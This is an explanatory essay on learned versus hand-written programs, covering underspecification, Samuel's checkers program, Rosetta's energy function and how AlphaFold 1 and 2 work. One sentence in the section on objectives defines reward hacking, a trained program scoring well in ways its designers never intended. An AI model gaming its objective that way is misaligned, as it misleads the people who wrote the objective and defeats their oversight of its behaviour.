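# Machine learning as an alternative to explicit programming: AlphaFold and other cases

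## Two ways to specify a program

For most of the history of computing, people wrote programs themselves, as step-by-step instructions for a computer to carry out. Machine learning is the main alternative. People supply examples or a way of scoring results, and a procedure running on the computer searches for a program that scores well. Machine learning produced AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, as well as the strongest programs for the board game Go and the language models behind chatbots.

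A hand-written program is one whose steps and rules people wrote. The behaviour of a learned program depends instead on numbers, its weights, that a training procedure adjusted. People still write a good deal of a learned program, though. They supply:

- the data, meaning the examples to learn from or the rules of a game to practise;
- the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations in which the weights sit;
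- the objective, a formula that scores outputs during training (a loss if lower is better, a reward if higher is better);
- the training procedure, which covers the rule for adjusting the weights, their starting values, the size of each adjustment and when to stop.

They do not choose the final values of the weights, and in a large system those values settle most of what the program does.

Programmers have long separated what a program should do from how it does it. Lampson (2021), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, calls the first the "specification" and the second the "code". Code satisfies a specification if the specification allows every behaviour a user can see. The specification for a sorting program is a relation between the input list and the output list, and a programmer may use any sorting method that satisfies it. Abreu and Pedersen (2024), in *Neuromorphic Programming*,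 point out that if someone writes a complete formal specification, a search algorithm can sometimes find code that provably meets it. In supervised learning, the specification is looser. It consists of example inputs with their correct answers and an error function, and training reduces the error until it is acceptably low. The examples cover only some of the possible inputs, and the acceptable error is seldom zero.

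### A worked example

Take a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A person who knows the rule writes F = 1.8C + 32 and is finished.

Now suppose nobody knows the rule, but somebody has data consisting of three pairs of readings: 0 °C is 32 °F, 10 °C is 50 °F and 20 °C is 68 °F. People choose a straight line, F = wC + b, as the architecture, with two weights, w and b, that both start at 0. They choose the mean squared error as the objective, which is the average of the squared differences between the program's outputs and the true answers. With both weights at 0, the program outputs 0 every time, so the error is (32² + 50² + 68²)/3 = 2,716.

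The training procedure is gradient descent. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases. For w it is (2/3)(−32·0 − 50·10 − 68·20) = −1,240, and for b it is (2/3)(−32 − 50 − 68) = −100. Both are negative, so raising either weight lowers the error. Each step subtracts 0.001 times its gradient from each weight. After one step, w = 1.24 and b = 0.1, and the error falls to about 1,427.

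The computer then repeats this many times. After 1,000 steps, w is about 2.66 and b about 17.7. The error is down to 82, although the slope is further from the true value than it was after the first step. The steps improve the weights jointly, so a single weight can get worse along the way. After 10,000 steps, w is 1.80 and b is 31.99, almost exactly the written rule. The step size matters too. At 0.01 instead of 0.001, the first step overshoots so far that the error rises from 2,716 to about 13,100, and further steps make it worse.

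A learned program's generalisation is how well it does on inputs outside its training data. This one correctly outputs 104 °F for 40 °C because people chose a straight line and the true relation is also a straight line.

### Many programs fit the same data

With a more flexible architecture, the three readings no longer determine the rule. The expression 0.01·C(C − 10)(C − 20) equals zero at 0, 10 and 20 °C, so adding it to the correct rule gives a program that still fits every training example exactly, with zero loss. At 40 °C, the added term raises the answer by 240 degrees, from 104 to 344.

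Suppose the program can also use C² and C³, each with its own weight. There are now four weights and only three examples, so infinitely many settings reach zero error. Which setting training reaches depends on the starting weights. Each gradient step changes the weights only in ways that affect the answers at 0, 10 and 20 °C, so training leaves unchanged any part of the starting weights that doesn't affect those answers. With small enough steps, and enough of them, training gives the following results.

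| Program | 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 32 | 50 | 68 | 104 |
| Written rule plus 0.01·C(C − 10)(C − 20) | 32 | 50 | 68 | 344 |
| Four weights, all starting at 0 | 32 | 50 | 68 | −107 |
| Four weights, w starting at 1, the rest at 0 | 32 | 50 | 68 | 10 |

Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many different programs score equally well in training and behave differently elsewhere. If the specification is only the examples and the error formula, none of the last three rows violates it. Lampson quotes the security researcher Gary McGraw: ["Without a specification, a system cannot be wrong, it can only be surprising."] The 344 looks wrong because people intended something that they never put into the data.

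The standard check on a learned program, testing it on examples held back from training, does not necessarily distinguish between the four programs. A held-back reading at 15 °C would reveal the error in the second row's program, which is off by nearly 4 degrees there. But if all the readings anyone ever takes are at 0, 10 or 20 °C, the held-back ones are too, and all four programs pass. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data of the kind it was trained on. To look for underspecification, they trained the same system several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. They then ran stress tests, each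 of which checks a particular behaviour that matters in use and that ordinary testing misses. They found underspecification in all four areas they examined, which were image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

When copies trained on identical data fail in different ways, the data did not force the failure, and a program with the right behaviour may have been available with an equally good training score. Bad data can also ruin a learned program, but it ruins every copy in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any program that scored as well as possible on those pictures would have used the ink, because the ink reflected the doctors' judgement. In the temperature example, a fourth reading, 104 °F at 40 °C, removes the ambiguity because four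 points determine four weights. Real systems have far more weights, and nobody can list every input that matters, so extra data narrows the choice of programs but doesn't reduce it to one.

### The objective is not inside the program

After training, the straight-line converter consists of one multiplication and one addition. It contains no readings or squared errors, and running it does not minimize anything, because the objective was used only to score candidate programs during training. The same is true of much larger systems. AlphaFold's objective compares predicted structures with experimental ones during training, but when people use AlphaFold on a new protein, they have no experimental structure to compare with.

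People supply the goal in the form of an objective, and training finds ways to score well on it, so it is imprecise to say, as people often do, that the system "learned a goal". The finished program may or may not contain something that works like a goal itself. Engineers sometimes build one in, as when a chess program searches for moves that lead to highly rated positions, and training might conceivably produce one. The evidence has to come from the program, because the objective alone doesn't show whether the program contains a goal. A program may even score well in a way that the people who wrote the objective never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

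### Why some tasks resist written steps

The temperature rule is short and people know it, so it makes little sense to get it by training. Other tasks have no short, known rule. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the usual explanation in *Tacit Knowing* (1962): "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may have no idea, or a quite mistaken one, of how she does it. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, but any description they could give of it would fit millions of other people. Polanyi mentions that even the likenesses British police built from a file of 550 facial features served only as one clue among others.

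Nobody can put into words all the steps by which they recognize a face, so a programmer can't write them into a program, but she can easily label ten thousand photographs with the name of the person in each. The labeled examples convey knowledge that instructions would leave out. Polanyi thought people teach each other in roughly this way: the teacher points at instances, and the pupil has to fill in what the teacher can't put into words. In machine learning the training procedure fills this in, and as the temperature table shows, it can do so in more than one way.

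Polanyi knew this argument had a limit. He allowed that motion studies might discover how cyclists keep their balance, but he claimed that people can ride without knowing this. So a task that nobody can write steps for today may become programmable later. Tasks can also be hard to program for reasons other than tacit skill. No biologist could ever look at a protein's chemical make-up and see its shape, the way people recognize a friend's face, so there was no human skill to put into words. But biologists did have many protein shapes determined by experiment, which were enough to start training a model.

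### From checkers to "Software 2.0"

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, complained that spelling out every method in minute detail was too time-consuming for programmers, and he wanted computers to learn from experience instead. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959), the best-known report of his work, claimed that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote the program after 8 or 10 hours of play.

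Samuel wrote most of his program by hand. It encoded the legal moves, looked at least three moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of measures of the board, such as mobility. Samuel wrote 38 candidate measures, and training determined which 16 were in use at any time, along with their weights and signs. The training procedure compared the score of an earlier position with the score that looking ahead gave for the current one, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. Two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights for the whole game and copied Alpha's if Alpha won.

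Samuel fixed one measure himself by specifying that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and could only get better at losing its pieces. He wrote that this measure was in effect one of the instructions that defined the task. It also closed a loophole that he described in a footnote. Training rewarded agreement between earlier and later scores, so without the fixed measure, a program could have achieved perfect agreement by scoring every position with something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

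The program's play was "extremely poor" at the start of the first series of 28 games, but by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. Its learning was erratic. Samuel made several changes to the training procedure and ran another 28 games, in which Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first series. He warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had switched off Beta's updates for some of the time. The openings stayed weak, and after 28 games the program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. The evidence is thin by later standards, but it was enough to show that the weights could come from play. Samuel also ran into Polanyi's problem. He reported that he could not define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use, and so could not program them.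 Some of the measures that did prove useful had nothing to do with the usual lore of the game, and he had found them more or less by accident.

Almost sixty years later, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, named the approach "Software 2.0" in a 2017 essay of that title, and the name stuck. He described neural networks, which are learned programs built from many layers of simple weighted sums, as a new way of writing software. O'Reilly's *The road to Software 2.0* summarises the thesis as programming by example, in which developers collect cases of correct and incorrect behaviour, label them, and train a model on them. Warden, then at Google, wrote in *Deep Learning is Eating Software* that he saw teams replacing explicit logic with trained models across hundreds of projects, and that developers were becoming teachers and curators of training data.

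Boykis (2017), a data scientist who replied to Karpathy's essay within weeks, quotes his warnings that such programs can fail in unintuitive and embarrassing ways or, worse, "silently fail", for example by adopting biases from data sets too large for anyone to examine properly. Holloway's *Software 2.0*, an explainer on the same idea, describes a choice developers sometimes face between a program they understand that works 90% of the time and one they understand less that works 99% of the time. The numbers are illustrative, and the choice is harder than it sounds because someone who doesn't understand a program may not know which 1% of cases will fail.

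In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, Karpathy later argued that the method works best on verifiable tasks. A system can practise a task if it can start a fresh attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. Checkers meets all three conditions, which helps explain why Samuel made progress with the computers of the 1950s. Many tasks that people care about don't meet them all, so the objective has to stand in for a judgement that no formula captures well.

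### Control and prediction

Boykis replied to Karpathy that the best way to understand software is to understand how people wrote it and to have source code that one can change. This reply combines two abilities. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a program will do on a new input. Controllability is how reliably they can make it do what they want and change one behaviour without disturbing others.

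A person can easily be able to change a program without being able to predict its output, or the reverse. A programmer who writes a chess program by hand can alter any rule in it, but usually cannot predict its next move, because the move depends on a search through more positions than a person could follow. If a learned temperature converter is on a sealed chip, anyone who has read out its two weights can predict every answer, but no one can change the weights because the chip is sealed.

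The converter also shows why a learned program is harder to control. Suppose the owner wants it to show 51 °F at 10 °C and to leave every other answer unchanged. In the hand-written version, this takes one extra line: if C is 10, answer 51. In the learned version, the owner can change the training example from 50 to 51 and train again. The best straight line through the new data gives 32.33, 50.33 and 68.33. The answer at 10 °C has moved only a third of the way to 51, and the answers at 0 and 20 °C have moved too. This happens because both weights affect almost every answer, and no line of code deals with 10 °C alone. A more flexible architecture could fit the new reading exactly, but its answer at 40 °C would again be undetermined.

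Samuel worked on his program in this indirect way. When an opponent blundered, the machine's earlier position looked better than it had been, which misled the training. He changed the training procedure, rather than correcting the weights by hand, so that an unexpectedly good result shifted the weights less than an unexpectedly bad one.

Warden argued that replacing software with a trained model involves no real loss of control, because in many large systems no single person understands what the software does anyway. He has a point about large systems, and O'Reilly likewise grants that traditional programming has its own risks. But Warden treats understanding a whole system and being able to trace one part of it as the same thing. Perhaps nobody understands all of a million-line billing program, but when it charges a customer twice, an engineer can usually find the lines responsible and change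 them. With a learned program, the engineer can read every weight and still not know which ones to change. How much this matters depends on how the system is built and what people need from it, so it has to be settled empirically, case by case.

### Proteins and how to score a predicted shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which living things use 20 standard kinds. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, the protein's structure, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Researchers work out structures by experiment, which often takes months or years, and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB).

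Since 1994, the CASP contest (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public and compare the predictions with the experimental results. Their main accuracy score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is a complete match. It is roughly the share of amino acids that lie close to their true positions, averaged over several distance cut-offs, from strict to loose. Another common measure, RMSD, is a typical distance between predicted and true atom positions, so lower is better. It is measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre; neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart. Because RMSD squares the distances before averaging them, one badly placed stretch of the chain can greatly worsen the score even if the rest is right. The same error affects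 GDT much less.

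## Protein folding with hand-written physics

Before AlphaFold, one way to predict a protein's structure was to write formulas for the forces between its atoms and have a computer search for the shape with the lowest energy. The justification was the biochemist Christian Anfinsen's proposal that a protein's natural shape is the one with the lowest free energy, which is energy adjusted for the tendency of molecules towards disorder. If so, the amino acid sequence alone determines the structure. Experiments support this proposal. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* (Marcu, Tăbîrcă and Tangney, 2022) explains that a protein that has lost its shape can fold back into it in a test tube and work again, without help from the cell.

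Anfinsen's hypothesis defines a protein's correct structure as the one with the lowest energy, whereas programmers have no such definition of the right answer for recognising faces. To use the hypothesis, a program needs a formula for the energy and a way to find the structure that minimises it.

In the late 1960s, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein has far too many possible shapes to try them all. Suppose each amino acid in a chain can take only three positions relative to its neighbours. A chain of 100 amino acids then has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer that checked a trillion of them every second would need more than 10²⁸ years. Many real proteins fold in under a second, so the chain can't be trying shapes at random. The forces must guide it towards its folded shape, and a program's search has to be guided too.

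### Simulating the motion

The most literal approach is molecular dynamics, in which the computer calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. This works for some proteins. In the best-known result, shown in Dror's Stanford lecture *Predicting Structures of Proteins and Other Biomolecules* (2024), Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues (2011) simulated 12 fast-folding proteins of up to 80 amino acids each and reached structures close to the experimental ones.

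Simulating folding took an enormous amount of computation. A simulation step usually covers about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), so one millisecond of folding takes around 500 billion steps, and each step requires calculating the forces among thousands of atoms. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues used Anton, a supercomputer designed for this one kind of calculation. Most proteins fold too slowly even for Anton. *Deep learning and protein structure modeling* (Baek and Baker, 2022) reports that simulations typically cover less than a millisecond, and that for all but the smallest proteins they explore only the region around the starting shape. Dror adds that the force formulas are not always accurate enough, and that simulations have difficulty reproducing some chemical bonds that form while a real protein folds.

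### How Rosetta searches

Someone who only wants the final structure doesn't need to follow the chain's actual path. Rosetta, a software package that David Baker of the University of Washington and his collaborators have developed over about 30 years, takes large artificial jumps instead. Dror describes the first stage, fragment assembly, as a loop:

1. Start with the chain stretched out.
2. Pick a stretch of three or nine amino acids at random.
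3. Look in a library of fragments, cut from structures in the PDB, for one with a similar sequence.
4. Bend the chosen stretch to the fragment's angles, which swings the rest of the chain into a new position.
5. Calculate the energy before and after the move.
6. If the energy fell, keep the move. If it rose, keep the move with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where ΔE is the rise and T is a setting called the temperature.
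7. Go back to step 2.

When T is 1, the program keeps 37% of the moves that raise the energy by 1 and only 0.7% of those that raise it by 5. It has to keep some of these moves, or it would get stuck in the first shape that no single move can improve, even if a much better one exists.

This first stage uses a simplified energy function that treats each side chain, the part that distinguishes one amino acid from another, as a single point. The program then fills in all the atoms and makes smaller moves, which it scores with a more detailed energy function. Because the moves are random, users run the whole search many times. They usually group the results by similarity and report the largest group, which favours a broad region of low energy over one structure that happened to score well.

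Programmers wrote every step of this loop in Rosetta, but the fragments come from experiments. The library greatly reduces the search by limiting each short stretch to arrangements already found in nature.

### What the energy contains

The energy itself is a weighted sum, much like the score in Samuel's checkers program:

E = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃ + …

Each E is a term that measures one feature of the shape, and each w is the weight on that term. Alford, Leaver-Fay and colleagues (2017), in *The Rosetta All-Atom Energy Function for Macromolecular Modeling and Design*, list 19 terms for proteins. These are the main ones:

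| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Weak pull between nearby atoms | 1.0 |
| Repulsion | Penalty for atoms that overlap | 0.55 |
| Solvation | Cost of removing water from around an atom | 1.0 |
| Electrostatics | Forces between electric charges | 1.0 |
| Hydrogen bonds | Bonds in which two atoms share a hydrogen | 1.0 |
| Backbone angles | How common the chain's angles are for that amino acid | 0.45 |
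| Side-chain shape | How common the side chain's arrangement is | 0.7 |

One textbook formula, ε[(σ/d)¹² − 2(σ/d)⁶], gives the energy of both attraction and repulsion between two atoms, where d is the distance between them, σ is the distance at which the energy is lowest, and ε is the strength of the attraction. The energy is −ε at d = σ, about +6.9ε when the atoms are 20% closer, and only −0.03ε at twice the distance, so atoms in a good structure pack closely without overlapping.

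Rosetta modifies this formula for practical reasons. When two atoms come closer than 0.6σ, it replaces the steep curve with a straight line, because the steepness interferes with the search. Beyond 6 Å, it ignores the force to save time. It also approximates the average effect of water instead of modeling individual water molecules. These choices are all explicit, so a chemist can examine and dispute each one.

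### How much of it is hand-written

The last two terms in the table come from statistics rather than physics. The program uses −ln P as the energy of an arrangement, where P is the arrangement's probability, estimated from known structures. An arrangement that occurs half the time has an energy of 0.69, and one that occurs 1% of the time has an energy of 4.6.

Researchers have fitted many of the numbers inside the physical terms to data as well. In *Simultaneous optimization of biomolecular energy function on features from small molecules*, Park, Bradley and colleagues (2016) adjusted about 100 of them together, including the size of each type of atom and the strength of its attraction. They judged each set of numbers against measured properties of small molecules and by tests on known protein structures, such as whether the true structure has a lower energy than wrong ones. A search procedure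 changed the numbers, ran roughly 800 tests, and used the scores to choose the next change. Each round took about 12 minutes, typically on 160 processor cores, and the fit settled after about 600 rounds, or 5 days. The result became Rosetta's default energy function in July 2017, according to the software's documentation (RosettaCommons, *Score types*).

This is training in the same sense as for the temperature converter, so "hand-written" is a matter of degree. Rosetta is still mostly hand-written, because its formulas limit how much fitting the numbers can change the results. When Park and colleagues first refitted about 80 numbers without changing the formulas, the results improved only slightly. To improve them further, they had to rewrite some of the physics, for instance to account for the direction from which water reaches an atom.

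### A small error can change the winner

The correct structure must have a lower energy than every other shape, so the balance between the energy terms matters as much as the terms themselves. An invented protein with two candidate shapes and two energy terms can illustrate this.

| Shape | Attraction | Hydrogen bonds | Total, equal weights | Total, hydrogen-bond weight halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
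| A | −10 | −4 | −14 | −12 |
| B | −12 | −1 | −13 | −12.5 |

Shape A scores better when the weights are equal, but B scores better when the weight on hydrogen bonds is cut to 0.5. The two shapes tie at a weight of two-thirds, where both score about −12.7. If A is the true structure and the weight is 0.5, even a perfect search will return B, the wrong answer.

*Systematic Comparison of Amber and Rosetta Energy Functions for Protein Structure Evaluation* (2018) tested Rosetta alongside Amber, another set of hand-written force formulas, and found wrong shapes that scored better than the correct ones. These errors came partly from the balance between the terms for angles, charges, water and hydrogen bonds. Refitting Rosetta's energy function to more varied data in 2016 had helped, as the new version did significantly better than its predecessor.

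### Two separate obstacles

A prediction can be wrong because the energy function is inaccurate or because the search never reached the right shape. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) distinguish these two problems in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, where they argue that AlphaFold learned an energy function of its own. It is often possible to tell which problem occurred by letting the experimental structure relax slightly and comparing its energy with that of the prediction. If the experimental structure has lower energy, the search missed it. If it has higher energy, the energy function is wrong, and a faster computer won't fix the prediction.

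Das (2011), in *Four Small Puzzles That Rosetta Doesn't Solve*, examined cases small enough that the search was unlikely to be the main cause of failure. One was a protein of 20 amino acids, and some involved as few as four building blocks. Rosetta still did poorly, and several lines of evidence pointed to approximations and omissions in its energy function. This was an older version of the function, but the result rules out a lack of computing power as the only problem.

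Both obstacles apply to larger proteins. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a review of CASP's history, reports that physics-based methods had some impressive successes on small targets in the early contests but did not scale to larger ones. Fragment assembly did better. Marcu and colleagues note that variations of it were the best predictors in 2010 and 2012 for proteins with no known relative to copy from, and that it was one of the two dominant tools in 2014.

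### Evidence from evolution

Researchers made more progress by adding information unrelated to forces. The simplest kind is the known structure of a related protein. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor usually keep a similar shape even when, as Dror says, only 15% of their amino acids still match. A program can copy the relative's structure and adjust it, which CASP calls template-based modelling. The problem is harder when no relative has a known structure, and CASP calls this free modelling.

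Related proteins can help even if nobody has determined any of their structures. Researchers collect the sequences of the same protein from many organisms and line them up position by position, which gives a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). Suppose the amino acids at positions 12 and 57 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation puts a bigger amino acid at position 12, the protein may no longer fit together unless another mutation puts a smaller one at position 57. Organisms with badly fitting proteins tend to die out, so over millions of years the two positions change together.

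This leaves a pattern that a program can detect by counting. Suppose an MSA has 100 sequences, and positions 12 and 57 each have a large amino acid in 50 of them. If the positions were independent, about 25 sequences would have large amino acids at both. If only 2 do, the positions are probably close together in the structure, although they are 45 places apart in the chain.

Simple counting also produces false positives. If position 12 touches 57, and 57 touches 80, then 12 and 80 will vary together without touching. Closely related organisms share mutations because they inherited them. Marks and colleagues (2011, abstract reproduced in Dror) dealt with this by fitting one statistical model to all the positions at once, which separates direct links from indirect ones. From sequences alone, they computed structures for 15 proteins of 50 to 260 amino acids. Over at least two-thirds of each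 protein, the error was between 2.7 and 4.8 Å, accurate enough to show the overall fold but not the positions of individual atoms.

The idea was decades old, but it became practical only after 2010, when there were far more sequences to compare and better methods for comparing them. A list of amino acids that touch eases both of Rosetta's problems. It rules out nearly all of Levinthal's shapes, and it counts against a wrong shape even if the energy formula favours it. Baek and Baker credit such constraints with extending Rosetta to larger and more complex structures. But the method needs many related sequences, and some proteins have few.

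### AlphaFold 1

The next improvement came from replacing the statistical model with a neural network trained on thousands of protein families. Jinbo Xu (2019) trained one to predict the distance between each pair of amino acids, rather than only whether they touch. His method predicted the correct fold for 21 of 37 hard targets from the 2016 contest. The best group in the contest had managed 11 by combining predicted contacts with fragment assembly. Xu ran his test after the contest, which makes it weaker evidence than a blind test, but his automatic server then predicted the correct fold for 17 of 32 hard targets in the 2018 contest.

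DeepMind entered the same contest with the first version of AlphaFold, now often called AlphaFold 1. It combines a learned part with a hand-written one.

The learned half is a neural network that DeepMind trained on PDB structures. It takes the protein's sequence and statistics from the MSA as input. For each pair of amino acids, it outputs a probability for each of 64 distance ranges, which span 2 to 22 Å and are each about 0.3 Å wide. For a chain of 100 amino acids, it outputs 4,950 sets of these probabilities, one per pair. It also predicts the angles of the backbone.

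These predictions are not yet a structure, and there may be no three-dimensional shape that satisfies them all. Marcu and colleagues point out that nothing in the network restricts it to distances that are possible together. The written half has to find the best compromise, and it does so in much the same way as Rosetta, by minimising an energy:

- DeepMind's researchers turned the distance probabilities into an energy using the same −ln P rule as Rosetta's statistical terms, after correcting for distances that are common in any protein.
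- They added a term for the predicted backbone angles.
- They added a term taken directly from Rosetta to stop atoms from overlapping.

None of the other weightings tried for the three energy terms did noticeably better than equal weights. The program then lowers this energy by gradient descent, changing the angles of one protein's chain while the network's parameters stay fixed. It repeats the descent many times from slightly altered shapes and keeps the structure with the lowest energy.

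This simple search was enough because the learned energy differed for each protein and guided it towards the right shape. AlphaFold 1 did not need a fragment library or Rosetta's elaborate sampling. DeepMind's researchers attributed much of the accuracy to the distance predictions.

The 2018 results came from a blind contest among 98 groups. The assessors split the proteins into 104 parts called domains, of which 43 counted as free modelling. AlphaFold 1 reached high accuracy, defined as a TM score of at least 0.7, on 24 of the 43, and the next best method did so on 14. The TM score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the overall predicted shape matches the real one. The assessors ranked the groups by adding up how far their predictions stood above the average. *Before and after AlphaFold2* (Bertoline, Lima and colleagues, 2023) reports totals of 52.8 for AlphaFold 1 and 36.6 for the runner-up.

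It was a large lead, but AlphaFold 1 still missed that mark on 19 of the 43 domains. The big jump in accuracy came two years later, when AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure directly.

### Reading and changing one term

Besides accuracy, Rosetta's users cared about being able to inspect and change its energy terms. When Rosetta gives one shape a lower energy than another, they can print out the terms and see whether hydrogen bonds, charges or something else made the difference. They can also change a single term. In a teaching example from the Meiler Lab (2018), one line of a script sets the weight on electrostatics to 0.42 and leaves all the other weights unchanged.

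In *Using experimental results of protein design to guide biomolecular energy-function development* (2026), Haddox, Rocklin and colleagues used this kind of access to find and repair a fault in Rosetta's energy function. They began with 21 small proteins that Rocklin and others had designed with Rosetta for an earlier study. The designs looked stable on the computer but not in the laboratory. The team tested about 16,000 variants, each with a single amino acid changed, and about 1% were much more stable than the original. In some of these, a smaller amino acid had replaced a larger one in the protein's core. A larger core usually makes a protein more stable, but in Rosetta's models of the original designs, the larger side chains overlapped with their neighbours. The team concluded that the energy function probably penalised overlaps too little.

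They therefore knew which numbers were probably wrong, and refitted 15 of them, which set the strength of the repulsion and the size and attraction of certain carbon and hydrogen atoms. On 54 experimental structures held back from the fitting, most of the excess overlap disappeared. Accuracy on three other tests stayed the same or rose slightly.

The repair took more work than editing one line. The team first tried to fit the energy function directly to the laboratory results, but the improvement did not carry over to new data. When they refitted the 15 numbers, they also had to check them against the older tests, because changing the repulsion affects the energy of every protein. With written terms, people know which physical effect they are changing, but they still have to run the program to see the result, as with a hand-written chess program. Haddox and colleagues also found signs of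 a second fault, an excessive attraction between polar side chains, which they left for others to fix.

Hand-written physics also remains useful where there is little data to learn from. Baek and Baker compare the hundreds of parameters in a classical energy function with the millions in AlphaFold 2, which needed tens of thousands of experimental structures to train on. No comparable set of structures exists for proteins built from artificial amino acids, but the formula for two overlapping atoms still applies to them.

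## AlphaFold 2: what people wrote and what training supplied

AlphaFold 1 predicted distances with a neural network, then used a hand-written search to find a structure that fitted them. For the next CASP contest, in 2020, DeepMind built a new system, AlphaFold 2, in which a single network takes in sequences and outputs the positions of atoms. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and reports the results.

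AlphaFold 1's training objective scored distances, so an error that barely affected the final structure could count as much as one that ruined it. AlphaFold 2's objective scores the atom positions themselves, and training uses the gradient of that score to adjust the whole network, including the weights that process the related sequences at the start.

### From a sequence to a structure

Given a protein of 100 amino acids whose structure is unknown, hand-written search programs first look through public databases for related sequences and line them up in an MSA. One of these databases, which the team built for AlphaFold and then released, covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The programs also search the PDB for related proteins with known structures. According to *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026), a guide that rebuilds the system in simplified code, the programs pass up to four of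 these to the network as templates. Many proteins have no useful template, and the network can work without one.

The network keeps two tables. The MSA table has a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The pair table has an entry for every pair of positions, so a chain of 100 amino acids needs 10,000 entries. Each entry in either table is a list of numbers. At the start, the pair table records only which two amino acids are involved, how far apart they are along the chain (any separation beyond 32 places counts as 32), and any information from the templates. It does not yet record which positions change together in evolution.

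The MSA and pair tables then pass through 48 blocks of calculations, which the team named the Evoformer. The blocks have the same layout, but each has its own weights. Every block uses information from each table to update the other.

To update the entry for positions 12 and 57, a block multiplies the numbers at position 12 by the numbers at position 57 in each sequence of the MSA, then averages the products. In the earlier example of 100 sequences, each position has a large amino acid 50 times, but only 2 sequences have large ones at both. If +1 stands for a large amino acid and −1 for a small one, the product is +1 in 4 sequences (2 with both large and 2 with both small) and −1 in the other 96, so the average is −0.92. If the two positions varied independently, the average would be close to 0. People wrote the multiplication and averaging, but training determines what the numbers represent,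 which may be more complicated than size.

Within the MSA table, entries exchange information through attention, a calculation that language models also use. For each entry, the block scores the entries in the same row, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. If three entries score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The pair table can change these scores. If it adds 2 to the second score, the weights become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. A position therefore has more influence on another when the pair table links the two closely. A similar step down each column compares the same position in different sequences.

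The pair table also has to describe something that can exist in three dimensions. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart. A triangle update helps with this by changing the entry for A and C using the combined entries for A–B and B–C, for every possible B. The update also lets the network detect indirect links, where two positions vary together only because both touch a third. It takes a lot of computation, because a chain of 100 amino acids has about a million such combinations and a chain twice as long has eight times as many.

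In the triangle update, DeepMind used the triangle rule to decide which entries should exchange information, and left the use of that information to training. The network can therefore still violate the 11 Å limit. AlQuraishi (2021), in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, thinks this approach was one of the best ideas in the design. He had built an earlier structure-prediction network and reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper before publication. His group, among others, had tried to impose the rule mathematically.

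### Placing the atoms

After the 48 blocks, a part of the network called the structure module turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid triangle of three backbone atoms, with a position and an orientation. All the triangles start at the same point and face the same way. The module then runs eight rounds, using the same weights each time. In each round, it calculates a shift and a turn for each triangle from the tables and the triangles' current positions.

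The triangles move independently, although neighbouring amino acids in a real protein are bonded together. Jumper and colleagues call this a "residue gas" (a residue is one amino acid in a chain). When Rosetta bends a chain, everything beyond the bend moves too, so improving one part can make another worse. Letting the bonds break temporarily allows the module to adjust every part of the protein at once.

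Hand-written code calculates the positions of the other atoms from bond lengths in the chemical literature and up to seven angles that the network predicts for each amino acid. The code then feeds the result back into the network as an extra input, normally three times, which the team calls recycling. A prediction therefore makes four passes through 48 blocks, or 192 blocks in all.

To watch a structure develop, the team trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks while keeping the main network's weights fixed. This gave them 192 intermediate structures for each protein. LmrP, a protein of 408 amino acids, had the right shape within the first few blocks. ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, has only 106 amino acids, but its shape changed several times and took nearly all the blocks to settle.

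The network's output can still contain stretched bonds or atoms that are slightly too close together, so a last step runs gradient descent with Amber's hand-written force formulas to repair the geometry. The atoms move very little, and accuracy as measured by GDT does not improve. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) reports a narrow test on one protein, in which the researchers had deliberately disturbed the network. Two different sets of force formulas shifted the backbone by a median of less than 1 Å at most settings and about 1.1 Å at the highest, excluding one anomalous setting. The energy function in AlphaFold 2 therefore makes small repairs to a structure the network has already selected, whereas Rosetta uses its energy function to select the structure.

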